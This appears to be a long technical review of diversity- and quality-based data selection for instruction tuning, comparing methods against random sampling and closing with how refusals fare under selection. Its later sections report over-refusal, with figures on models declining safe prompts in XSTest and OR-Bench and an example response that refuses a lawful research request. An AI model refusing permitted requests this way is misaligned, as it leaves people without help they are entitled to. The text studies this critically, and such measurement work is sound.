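A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets that favours sets whose vectors span a large volume. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, used one to combine diversity and quality. The probability of a subset Y is proportional to the determinant of a matrix with one row and one column per example:

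P(Y) ∝ det(L_Y), with L_ij = q_i q_j K_ij

K_ij is the similarity between examples i and j, and q_i is the quality of example i. For two examples, the determinant is q_1² q_2² (1 − K_12²), which is the squared area of the parallelogram their vectors span. If both examples have quality 1, the determinant is 0.19 when their similarity is 0.9 and 1 when their similarity is 0. If one example in the unrelated pair had a quality of only 0.5, that pair's determinant would be 0.5² = 0.25, which is still higher than 0.19.

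The dot product doesn't work as the similarity measure for large subsets. Vectors with 4,096 numbers can't span a volume in more than 4,096 dimensions, so every larger subset has a determinant of zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this with K_ij = exp(−γ |x_i − x_j|²), where γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Finding the most probable subset of a given size is again NP-hard, so they use a greedy algorithm. Each step adds the example that contributes the most new volume, which is the one farthest from any combination of the chosen vectors. Farthest-first traversal, by contrast, measures only the distance to the nearest chosen vector.

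They compared several kinds of vector by using each to select 10,000 of 50,000 examples, then fine-tuning Llama 7B on the selection. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Selection | Alpaca | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 57% |
| Gradients scaled to length 1 | 26% | 58% |
| Gradients without scaling | 8% | 54% |
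| Llama 7B embeddings | 21% | 53% |
| MPNet embeddings of the instruction | 20% | 58% |
| Longest responses, no diversity | 39% | 64% |
| Scaled gradients and long responses | 41% | 64% |
| All 50,000 | 21% | 64% |

On Alpaca, scaled gradients worked better than both kinds of text embedding. On UltraChat, which is more varied, the choice of vectors hardly mattered and random selection was about as good. Wang and colleagues conclude that random selection may be adequate for an already diverse dataset after basic deduplication.

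The evidence that gradients work better on Alpaca is mixed. On a set of ordinary benchmarks, the model trained on the subset chosen with scaled gradients averaged 21.7, behind those for Llama embeddings (22.5) and MPNet (22.9). As a judge, GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher scores, and that model wrote somewhat longer ones than the models trained with text embeddings. Choosing the longest responses had a much larger effect than any diversity method, and adding diversity to that gained 2 points on Alpaca and nothing on UltraChat.

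Scaling matters because short responses tend to have large gradients, so the algorithm favours them without it. The trained model's answers averaged only 34 tokens without scaling and 104 with it. Selecting without scaling would also keep many short refusals, but because they are short, which is a bad reason to keep them.

### DEITA's filter

Clusters, facility location and determinants all consider diversity across the whole subset. A cheaper approach ranks the pool by quality and checks for diversity on the way down. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, introduced a method of this kind, DEITA:

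1. Give every example a quality score q and a complexity score c.
2. Sort the pool by q × c, highest first.
3. Go down the list and keep an example only if it is far enough from the nearest example already kept.
4. Stop when the budget is full.

To create training data for the model that scores complexity, ChatGPT rewrote 2,000 instructions five times each, making them harder every time. It then ranked all six versions of each instruction together, because it gave them nearly equal marks when it scored them one at a time. The quality scorer came from a similar process in which ChatGPT improved the responses instead.

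The inequality in step 3 is printed the wrong way round. Liu and colleagues define d as the cosine distance to the nearest kept example and keep a new one if d < τ, with τ = 0.9. As written, this rule accepts near-duplicates and rejects the most unusual examples, the opposite of their stated aim. The rule works if d is cosine similarity, so that an example stays only when its similarity to every kept example is below 0.9. Anyone implementing the method should use that version, which has the same form as Meta's filter for Llama 3.

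Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 and fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on them. The model scored 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, compared with 5.84 when fine-tuned on a random 6,000. To test the diversity filter by itself, they first narrowed the pool to examples with similar values of q × c. Fine-tuning on examples chosen by the filter then gave a score of 6.17, compared with 5.82 for random selection.

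This filter removes near-duplicates but doesn't ensure coverage. If the 6,000 highest-scoring examples were all about programming and no two had a similarity of 0.9 or more, the subset would contain only programming examples. Yu and colleagues similarly object that diversity is a property of the whole collection and that a check at the second step comes too late.

### Covering concepts with H-MSAE

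H-MSAE, from Cui and colleagues, applies coverage to concepts instead of neighbourhoods. It mainly uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the embedding. Each position in the list tends to respond to one recognisable feature of the text, and H-MSAE treats each position as a concept.

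This autoencoder has 16,384 positions. During training, the first 1,024 and the first 4,096 must each also rebuild the embedding on their own, so the early positions learn broad concepts and the later ones learn finer detail. The method links each fine concept to up to four broader ones that tend to be active in the same examples. An example about sourdough could also count towards baking and, more weakly, towards cooking.

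Each concept f contributes to the subset's score according to

φ( Σ over chosen i of ω_i z_if ), with φ(t) ≈ t^0.85

where z_if is how strongly example i activates the concept, and ω_i is the square root of the example's quality divided by the pool's average. The exponent below 1 gives diminishing returns, but only gentle ones. If the first unit of a concept adds 1 to the score, the second adds 0.80 and the hundredth still adds about 0.43. A concept that the subset lacks entirely is therefore worth little more than twice as much as one it already covers a hundred times.

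To choose 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, the program considers at most 43 random candidates for each pick and takes the one that raises the score most. Cui and colleagues compared it with other methods on the same pool, averaging results from six tests with fixed answers and three that a language model judged:

| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.54 | 57.33 | 50.31 |
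| DEITA | 55.18 | 57.72 | 50.21 |
| QDIT | 56.84 | 60.39 | 51.56 |
| MIG | 57.39 | 60.63 | 50.79 |
| H-MSAE | 58.18 | 61.61 | 51.83 |
| All 939,000 examples | 57.15 | 56.51 | 53.59 |

MIG has a language model tag every example and then spreads the selection over a graph of the tags. With three training runs each, H-MSAE beat MIG by 0.6 to 1.6 points on four models, so the advantage looks real.

The 4-point gain over random selection on Qwen3 8B is doubtful. The random subset scored 66.7 on MMLU, while every other subset scored between 77.5 and 78.3, which suggests a faulty run. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full pool beat every subset, and H-MSAE scored lower than random selection on the tests with fixed answers (63.0 against 64.6). Its overall lead came from the judged tests.

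H-MSAE is also faster, taking 7 hours and 22 minutes on one GPU, compared with 11 hours and 38 minutes for DEITA and more than 36 hours for MIG, most of which went to tagging. In H-MSAE, quality scoring took about four hours and embedding about three. Training and applying the autoencoder took five minutes, and selection took 29 seconds.

The design's length quotas could remove short refusals. Cui and colleagues found that their quality scorer gave short examples higher scores, so they divided the pool by length into 40 groups of equal size and made each group's quota proportional to its average length. Equal quotas would take 1,250 examples from each group, but a group whose conversations are a tenth of the average length keeps only 125 of its roughly 23,000 conversations.

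### Greedy Information Projection

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning the Query Space*, combine quality and diversity in one update. Greedy Information Projection starts with a score w_j for each example and picks the one with the largest square. If that is example s, it then lowers every other score according to similarity:

w_j ← w_j − λ × sim(j, s) × w_s

Suppose A scores 0.9, its near-copy B scores 0.85 and an unrelated example C scores 0.6. B has a similarity of 0.95 to A, and C has 0.1. With λ = 1, picking A lowers B's score to about 0 and C's to 0.51, so C is picked next. With λ = 0, the rule takes the top scores.

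Because the rule squares the scores, it can also choose bad examples. A fourth example with a score of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9 to A would drop to −0.71. The square of that score is larger than C's, so the rule would pick this low-scoring example second, even though it closely resembles A. Setting negative scores to zero would prevent that, but it departs from the theory behind the method.

Dong and colleagues selected about 500 or 1,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples and tested three models on three benchmarks. The best variant beat the full dataset in seven of the nine cases. But a random 1,000 examples also beat the full dataset on MT-Bench for all three models, so training on less of Alpaca probably accounts for much of the benefit.

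### Where quality scores help and where they undo diversity

Quality scores help most when the pool contains many bad examples. Liu and colleagues compared a pool of strong instruction data with a weaker, more redundant one. Choosing by their quality score alone raised the MT-Bench score over random selection by 0.35 on the strong pool (from 5.84 to 6.19) and by 0.74 on the weak one (from 4.93 to 5.67).

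On Tülu 3, quality seems to matter more than coverage. Cui and colleagues compared subsets with the same mix of lengths on Qwen3 4B. Random selection averaged 56.64, selection by quality alone 58.14 and H-MSAE 58.86. Selecting by quality alone therefore achieved about two thirds of H-MSAE's gain over random selection. The H-MSAE subset was also barely more diverse than a random one. Its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions its embeddings fill, was 158 compared with 156. The coverage rule mostly let quality rise without reducing diversity. MIG also raised quality, but the effective rank of its subset fell to 149.

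Selecting data with a poor score can be worse than using no score. When Liu and colleagues chose the examples whose responses the model predicted worst, MT-Bench fell to 1.89 on the weak pool, because these examples typically had very short responses. DEITA's combined score also did badly on Tülu 3. The subset it selected averaged 3.78 on DEITA's own quality measure, compared with 3.85 for a random subset, and had a lower effective rank. A likely reason is that the method multiplies quality by complexity and sums complexity over a conversation's turns, so a long, mediocre conversation can outrank a short, excellent one.

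Weighing in quality threatens diversity most when the score is consistently low for one kind of response. DEITA's quality scorer was trained on responses that ChatGPT had made more helpful, detailed and creative, and a brief refusal is none of these. Suppose ordinary answers score about 4 and refusals about 1.5. DEITA selects 6,000 examples, the top 2% of its pool, so ranking by score would probably exclude every refusal. If examples are drawn with probability proportional to their score, as they could be in kMQ, a refusal is about 38% as likely to be drawn as an ordinary answer in the same cluster. H-MSAE uses the square root of the score, so a refusal counts about 61% as much as an ordinary answer towards coverage.

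Ranking examples within each cluster helps keep whole subjects from being dropped, because cooking examples no longer compete with code. Refusals would still rank last in each cluster. To keep them, the developer has to compare refusals with other refusals, using a score that measures whether declining was right and how well the response did it.

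## Checking the subset against a random one

A random subset takes no effort to choose, so a selection method is worth using only if it gives a better model than random sampling does. The direct test is to train on both kinds of subset and compare the models. A check that takes much less compute is to compare the diversity of the selected subset with that of, say, 20 random subsets of the same size before training. This check is useful only if the diversity measure predicts how well the trained model will do.

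### Measures of diversity

*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* tested 11 existing diversity measures and a new one, NovelSum. The researchers built 53 subsets of 10,000 examples from a pool of 396,000, which combined WizardLM with two sets of conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each subset and scored each resulting model on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, another test in which GPT-4 judges the answers. They converted each score to a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations, and added each model's two z-scores. They did the same for Qwen-2.5-7B with 25 subsets.

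The table shows how well each measure tracked performance. Each figure is the average of two correlations, one based on the scores and one on their ranks.

| Measure | What it computes | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Share of distinct tokens in each example | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | The same, adjusted for length | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Log determinant | Volume that the chosen vectors span | 0.68 | 0.60 |
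| Nearest-neighbour distance | Average distance to the nearest other chosen example | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Sum of cosine distances | All pairs of chosen examples | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | Similarity of the pool to its nearest chosen examples | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct directions | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Sum of Euclidean distances | All pairs of chosen examples | 0.81 | 0.51 |
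| Cluster inertia | Squared distances to the centres of 200 clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius | Typical standard deviation of the embedding's numbers | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Partition entropy | Evenness over 1,000 clusters of the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | Distances weighted by rank and density | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum adds up a "novelty" for each chosen example x_i:

v(x_i) = Σ over the other chosen x_j of (1 / rank_ij) × σ(x_j)^0.5 × d(x_i, x_j)

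Here d is cosine distance, and rank_ij is 1 for the chosen example nearest to x_i, 2 for the next nearest, and so on. Dividing by rank makes close neighbours count most. In a plain sum, distances to faraway examples dominate, so a subset full of copies can score as well as one without any. The density σ(x_j) is one divided by the average distance from x_j to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. It makes small differences count for more in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where a model may still learn different things from similar-looking examples.

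With plain distance and two neighbours for the density, the subset 0, 11 and 30 from the earlier pool of eight points (0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30) has densities of about 0.67, 1 and 0.05. For the novelty of 0, its nearest neighbour in the subset contributes 11 and the outlier contributes 30 × 0.23 / 2 = 3.5, where 0.23 is the square root of the outlier's density, giving 14.5 in total. But the outlier's novelty is about 31, because the formula weights each distance by the density of the other example. NovelSum therefore doesn't penalise a subset for containing isolated junk.

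The LLaMA correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.55 without the rank weights, to 0.91 without the density, and to 0.76 with the density itself instead of its square root. These tests used the same subsets as the headline result, so 0.97 may partly reflect settings that happen to suit those subsets, and the 0.90 on Qwen is a fairer estimate.

Both figures are still easier to achieve than they look. In 24 of the LLaMA subsets, the researchers had deliberately repeated examples, and in the extreme case the whole subset was one example repeated 10,000 times. A measure can get a high correlation by identifying these subsets, but a developer usually wants to choose between reasonable ones. The next table compares the methods a developer might use, with NovelSum first and the summed z-scores second. It includes DEITA's filter and QDIT without their quality scores.

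| Selection | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.675 / 1.20 | 0.408 / 0.87 |
| K-means, equal quotas | 0.693 / 1.32 | 0.440 / 1.06 |
| K-center greedy | 0.687 / 1.31 | 0.505 / 1.45 |
| QDIT | 0.673 / 1.25 | 0.403 / 1.23 |
| DEITA's filter | 0.671 / 1.05 | 0.495 / 1.35 |

Across these five methods, the rank correlation between NovelSum and performance is 0.9 on LLaMA and 0.7 on Qwen. On Qwen, QDIT has a slightly lower NovelSum score than random selection, although it produced a clearly better model. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but NovelSum seems more useful for identifying bad subsets than for ranking good ones.

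Facility location's 0.08 on Qwen probably involves an error. Subsets with 1,000 distinct examples, each repeated ten times, scored 3.56 (in units of 100,000), while subsets with 10,000 distinct random examples scored 3.54. More distinct examples can only bring the pool closer to the subset, so the subsets with 10,000 should have scored higher. But facility location did badly on Qwen even without the repeated subsets. It scored k-center lowest of the five methods, although k-center produced the best model.

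### Did these methods beat random selection?

Every method beat random selection on Qwen, and all but DEITA's filter did on LLaMA. The gains on LLaMA were small. K-means scored 6.33 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.18 for random selection, and both scored 75.5 on AlpacaEval. The best method also differed between the two models, and DEITA's filter ranked last on LLaMA but second on Qwen.

K-center did worse than random selection when Yu and colleagues tested it on WizardLM, but better than random here. The likely reason is that the researchers first removed mostly non-English text and examples shorter than 256 tokens, the latter partly because they tended to be outliers. That left much less junk for farthest-first traversal to pick.

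They also turned NovelSum into a selection method, NovelSelect, which always adds the example with the largest novelty. On LLaMA it did best of all, with 6.47 on MT-Bench and 78.07 on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs. They didn't test it on Qwen. Despite its density weights, NovelSelect behaves like a method that maximizes spread. Its facility location score equals k-center's and is well below that of random selection. In the eight-point pool, starting from 0, it picks 30 and then 12, as farthest-first traversal does.

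### Comparing the subset's clusters with the pool's

Pandia and colleagues measure how closely a subset resembles its pool. They embed each prompt with its answer, group the pool into clusters, and compute the share of examples in each cluster, P_j for the pool and Q_j for the subset. They compare the two with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P_j log(P_j / M_j) + ½ Σ Q_j log(Q_j / M_j), with M_j = (P_j + Q_j) / 2

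The divergence is 0 when the two subsets have the same share of examples in each cluster, and log 2, or about 0.69, when they have no cluster in common. Since it depends on the clustering, it is averaged over ten random starts and over many numbers of clusters, from two up to the size of the subset.

For the earlier clusters of 900, 90 and 10 examples and a budget of 30, the divergence is 0.20 with equal quotas, 0.034 with square-root quotas and 0.004 with proportional quotas. Proportional quotas give the lowest divergence even though they leave out the smallest cluster, so a low divergence doesn't mean that the subset contains every kind of example.

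This measure produced the correlations of −0.71 to −0.90 with accuracy mentioned earlier. Random subsets matched the pool most closely, so the measure is good for detecting a skewed subset but of little use for showing that a subset is better than a random one.

Their own selection method doesn't minimise this divergence either, because it takes one random example from each cluster, whatever the cluster's size. On the three sets of everyday reasoning questions, it did about as well as random selection and only occasionally better. Pandia and colleagues argue that this is expected, because a random sample already covers a pool with a single subject. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if clustering had no effect. Accuracy did rise more steadily with subset size with their method than with random selection. Taking the example that the model predicted worst in each cluster, instead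 of a random one, brought no improvement.

They expected a larger advantage on Tülu 3, which mixes many subjects. The table shows scores for OLMo 2 7B, with random selection first and clustering second. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems.

| Share of the 50,000 examples | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9 / 61.6 | 47.4 / 48.6 | 30.8 / 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 / 62.6 | 48.8 / 48.8 | 36.5 / 31.8 |
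| 10% | 61.6 / 62.7 | 48.5 / 49.6 | 31.1 / 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 / 62.1 | 49.6 / 48.9 | 36.4 / 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 / 62.6 | 48.2 / 48.4 | 37.5 / 40.2 |
| All | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Clustering beats random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, ties in one and loses in three. Averaged over the five sizes, it is ahead by 0.9 points on MMLU, 0.4 on BBH and 0.9 on HumanEval. The MMLU result is the most convincing because clustering wins at every size. On HumanEval, the score for random selection falls from 36.5 to 31.1 when the subset doubles from 5% to 10%, then rises back to 36.4. More data shouldn't make a model five points worse at code, so much of the variation in the HumanEval scores is probably noise, including clustering's loss at 5% and its win at 25%.

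### The case for random sampling

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) make one of the best-known arguments that random sampling is hard to beat. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, they selected 10,000 examples from each of two large pools. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million mostly synthetic examples, and about 440,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat. They fine-tuned two models on each subset and averaged six scores for reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

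They tested six methods and trained on five random subsets for comparison. Four of the methods rank examples by a score for quality, difficulty or influence, and 13 of their 16 results were below the average of the random runs. The other two select for diversity. DiverseEvol uses farthest-first traversal, and ZIP looks for subsets that a file-compression program can't shrink much because they contain little repeated text.

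| Pool and model | Five random subsets | DiverseEvol | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.04 to 59.26 | 59.58 | 58.76 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.64 to 54.01 | 53.45 | 52.89 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.52 to 59.55 | 59.70 | 60.50 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.79 to 54.35 | 52.06 | 54.59 |

Xia and colleagues concluded that no method was significantly better than random selection, since the lowest p-value was 0.30, above the 0.05 threshold. But their test had almost no chance of finding a difference. It compared a method's scores on several tasks with random selection's scores on the same tasks, without pairing the scores by task. Scores ranged from about 38 on one task to over 80 on another, and that variation hides any difference of a point or two between methods.

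A test on the averages couldn't have reached significance either. If a method is no better than random selection, its single run has a one in six chance of beating all five random runs, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. In the table, the diversity methods beat all five in four of eight cases, and the expected number by chance alone is between one and two. The eight cases aren't independent, but this looks more like a small advantage for diversity than no advantage.

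Xia and colleagues' test of DiverseEvol was also unfair to farthest-first traversal. They wrongly believed that the method needed a table of all pairwise distances, which would have taken over a terabyte of memory, so they chose the examples in three rounds and didn't update the distances within a round. A round could therefore fill up with near-copies, as in DiverseEvol's printed pseudocode, but here each round had thousands of picks instead of 100.

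Xia and colleagues also tried choosing the highest-scoring examples within each cluster instead of across the whole pool. On OpenHermes, this improved the results of the four scoring methods in six of eight cases, by up to 4.9 points, but all eight results still fell below the random average. Choosing by length within each cluster worked better. It beat every random run on Llama 3 8B with both pools, but gave ordinary results on Qwen2-7B.

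*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested four selection methods on LLaMA 7B in more than 60 configurations, using four data pools and budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The best method varied between configurations. Cherry, which scores difficulty, did best on Dolly with 5,000 examples and worst with 10,000. Only DEITA beat random selection consistently on AlpacaEval, and its lead shrank as the budget grew. DEITA also ranks examples by quality and complexity, so its lead may not come from diversity.

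The ranking of methods also depended on the benchmark. Random selection was the worst method on MMLU but competitive on a wider set of tests. Training on the full pool was best on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction. At larger budgets, methods that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model meets explicit requirements such as a word limit. A developer who runs only one benchmark could therefore pick a method that does poorly on another.

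In the same study, random subsets drawn only from examples that none of the methods had chosen usually gave the worst models, so the methods do tend to find useful examples. A random subset of the full data also contains some useful examples, which may be why it does nearly as well as the subsets the methods choose.

### Diversity in the responses

Li, Li and colleagues, in *From Macro to Micro* (2026), asked what kind of diversity matters. They collected 117,000 prompts and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write every response, so that quality would be fairly even. They then built series of subsets, from the least to the most diverse they could make, by varying one of three things in either the prompts or the responses:

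- the number of embedding clusters
- the number of tags that a language model assigns for subject, intent and similar features
- the number of distinct tokens, counting only those that appear 10 to 500 times, which leaves out words like "the" as well as most names and typos

The experiments involved training hundreds of models, mostly Llama 2 7B. Each model's score compares its answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, and a score of 50 is a tie. The table gives the gain in score from the least to the most diverse subset, estimated from a line fitted to each series.

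| What varies | 10,000 examples | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of prompts | 2.37 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Clusters of responses | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Tags on prompts | 4.93 | 3.75 | 2.07 |
| Tags on responses | 3.61 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Tokens in responses | 5.35 | 6.68 | 10.06 |

Embedding clusters, which many selection methods rely on, made little difference. Even the gain from clustering prompts shrank as the subsets grew, probably because a larger subset covers most subjects anyway. Token variety in the responses had the largest effect, which makes sense because SFT trains the model only on responses.

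Two things cast doubt on the size of that effect. The judge was the same model that wrote the training responses, so it may be biased towards answers that resemble its own. Li and colleagues report that the judge reversed only 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this bias. The effect also disappeared when they counted whole words instead of tokens. They attribute this to words matching the model's input less closely, but if varied vocabulary helps a model generalise, varied words should help too.

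Response length could also explain the score, since the correlation between them was 0.73, higher than for any measure of diversity. But when all responses were kept near 500 tokens, data with more varied tokens still produced better models, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Average distance between embeddings predicted performance poorly here. Its correlation with the score was 0.11 for prompts and −0.44 for responses, whereas the correlation for the sum of cosine distances was 0.76 in the LLaMA experiments with 53 subsets. Some of those subsets were one example repeated 10,000 times, so every distance was zero and the model presumably performed very badly. A few such extremes can create a strong correlation. In the Qwen experiments, which excluded them, the correlation was 0.51.

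### Why the results differ

Most of the studies ran each method only one to three times, which is too few to reliably detect a small advantage. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, the average score varied between random subsets with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points. If a method's true advantage is one point and the standard deviation is 0.8, a developer needs about ten runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting it. With three runs each, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and only if all three selected subsets beat all three random ones. Doing more runs with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small number of added parameters, may not solve this. Diddee and Ippolito found that LoRA results didn't predict which method would win with full fine-tuning.

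Random selection does well when the pool is already balanced. Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from a very unbalanced pool of 5.8 million, most of which came from two sources. Ordinary random selection averaged 44.5 over seven tests. Drawing equal numbers from each source, until the smaller ones ran out, raised the average to 47.5 without any embeddings. When they selected 939,000 examples from a different pool, the same change made almost no difference (74.6 against 74.7).

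The pool can also matter more than the selection rule. In the NovelSum experiments, 10,000 random examples from the combined pool scored 1.20 on LLaMA, compared with 0.83 for ShareGPT alone, 0.07 for Alpaca and −0.14 for Dolly. Some of that gap probably comes from data quality, but it is still larger than the gap between random selection and any diversity method in the same experiments.

Duplicates hurt random selection less when the budget is small. Suppose a pool of 400,000 examples contains 40,000 distinct ones with ten copies each. A random subset of 10,000 would still hold about 8,950 distinct examples. A subset of 200,000 would hold nearly all 40,000, so about 80% of it would be repeats. A method that avoids duplicates has much more to gain at the larger budget. But deduplicating the pool before sampling at random would also fix most of the problem, so a random subset of the deduplicated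 pool is the fairer baseline.

Most comparisons give each method the same number of training examples but leave out the compute needed to choose them. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as reading it, and Pandia and colleagues trained for three passes over the data. Embedding the whole pool with the same model therefore takes about as much compute as training on a ninth of it. Selecting 5% of the pool by clustering and then training on it takes about as much compute as training on a random 16%.

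On Tülu 3, that changes the result at small sizes. Clustering with 5% of the data beats random selection with 15% on MMLU (62.6 against 61.9), but loses on BBH (48.8 against 49.6) and HumanEval (31.8 against 36.4). Clustering does better at larger sizes, beating random selection on all three benchmarks with 15% of the data against 25%, for about the same total compute.

After up to two hours of embedding, NovelSelect takes about an hour on eight H100 GPUs to choose 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning on them takes another hour. In the same four hours, a developer could train on 40,000 random examples, but the researchers didn't test that alternative. Training on the full pool would take about 40 hours. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that, for three of their four pools, running DEITA's selection cost about twice as much as fine-tuning on the whole pool. For Alpaca, they estimated $33.80 for selection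 and $15.60 for fine-tuning.

This extra compute matters less if a developer reuses the embeddings for many subsets or computes them with a smaller model. It also shrinks relative to training compute as the budget grows. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+, which embeds the entire pool, justified its extra compute only from about 326,000 selected examples upwards. At that size, RDS+ averaged 50.9, about the same as training on all 5.8 million examples. This is again evidence for targeted selection rather than for diversity. Most of the other methods they tried at this scale did worse than balanced random selection.

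Selecting for diversity seems to give a small advantage over random selection, often about a point or less, mainly when the pool is unbalanced or repetitive. A developer should first deduplicate the pool and balance its sources, then test whether a more complicated method adds anything. With time for only a few training runs, they probably won't be able to tell whether it does.

### What the benchmarks leave out

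None of these comparisons tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, abstains when it lacks an answer, or gives accurate confidence estimates. The judged chat tests consist mostly of ordinary requests, for which judges usually prefer an attempt to a refusal. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU reward lucky guesses but not abstaining. Ivison and colleagues included SQuAD, a reading test, but every question in the 2016 version they cite has an answer in the passage. The closest test was TruthfulQA, which Diddee and Ippolito included in their wider set. It measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but not whether it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

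A subset with no refusals or abstentions could therefore score as well on these tests as one that kept them all, or better.

In several studies, the data preparation may have removed such examples before selection started. The NovelSum experiments excluded anything under 256 tokens, which would rule out most short refusals and answers that amount to "I don't know". Li and colleagues replaced every original response, so any remaining refusals and hedges came from a single model. Xia and colleagues used a version of WildChat with only non-toxic prompts, which leaves few harmful requests to refuse.

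Ivison and colleagues give an example of how selection can damage an ability that the developer isn't measuring. They used RDS+ to choose 939,000 examples that resembled Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. The model scored 84.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.4 for balanced random selection. But it scored lower than the random baseline on SQuAD (66.3 versus 87.4) and on TydiQA, which tests question answering in many languages (49.4 versus 68.8).

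## Whether appropriate refusals survive selection

A fine-tuning pool can contain refusals even if the developer never added any. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* gives the example of ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that includes some refusals. Vicuna, which was trained on these conversations, declines to explain how to kill someone. Such examples are few, and a selection method can remove most of them without the developer noticing.

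### What a model should refuse

CoCoNot, a dataset from Ai2, sorts the requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out into five kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of request | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | How do I get into my neighbour's house unseen? | Declines |
| Incomplete | Is it cheaper by train? | Asks which journey the user means |
| Unsupported | Listen to this song and write down the words | Explains that it can't process audio |
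| Indeterminate | What will copper cost on 3 May 2040? | Explains that nobody can know |
| Humanizing | What did you have for breakfast? | Explains that it is a program and doesn't eat |

Selection may affect these kinds of refusal differently. A question about what a model ate for breakfast is unusual, so even an embedding of the prompt alone may set it apart. But a request to transcribe a recording looks much like a request for the lyrics of a well-known song, which a model might be able to fulfill. Nearly all the refusal experiments described below concern unsafe requests, so they are weak evidence about the other four kinds.

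Some refusals in a pool are also mistakes. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* used an automatic classifier to sort 2,483 safety examples by behaviour, and some of the responses refused safe instructions. One prompt asks for research on Kentucky's laws about store robberies, but the response says that robbery is illegal and should be avoided, without describing the laws. A method that kept as many refusals as possible would keep this one too.

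### Tests for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about killing a Python process or stealing a car in a video game. It also contains 200 contrasting prompts, made with the smallest edits that would turn the safe prompts into clearly unsafe requests. A model that answers everything does perfectly on the safe prompts and badly on the unsafe ones, so the results on both sets have to be considered together.

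They classified every response by hand. The table shows full refusals only and leaves out responses that refused in part.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without a system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

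A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Adding a cautious system prompt made both models refuse more requests of every kind.

Röttger and colleagues think the main cause of over-refusal is lexical overfitting, in which a model refuses because of a word such as "kill", regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suspect that "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests in Llama 2's safety data, but they couldn't check because Meta hasn't published the data. If they are right, a subset needs both refusals and harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

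*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five prompts that were meant to look risky but be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless, and about 80,000 passed. About 1,000 of these form a hard subset, which several of the strongest models at the time refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful prompts.

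Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful, or up to about 1,400 of the 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse these prompts, so they could make up a noticeable part of the hard subset unless further checks removed them. Some apparent over-refusals in that subset may therefore be correct.

In a test of 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than older ones from the same family, so the trade-off isn't fixed. But a developer who sees refusals of harmless prompts fall after selecting data should check whether refusals of harmful ones fell as well.

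*XSTest* has become easy for newer models. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed group of models refused on average 12% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, 6% of the prompts in the full *OR-Bench* and 40% of the prompts in *FalseReject*. The last figure is high partly because they kept a prompt only if at least one model refused it.

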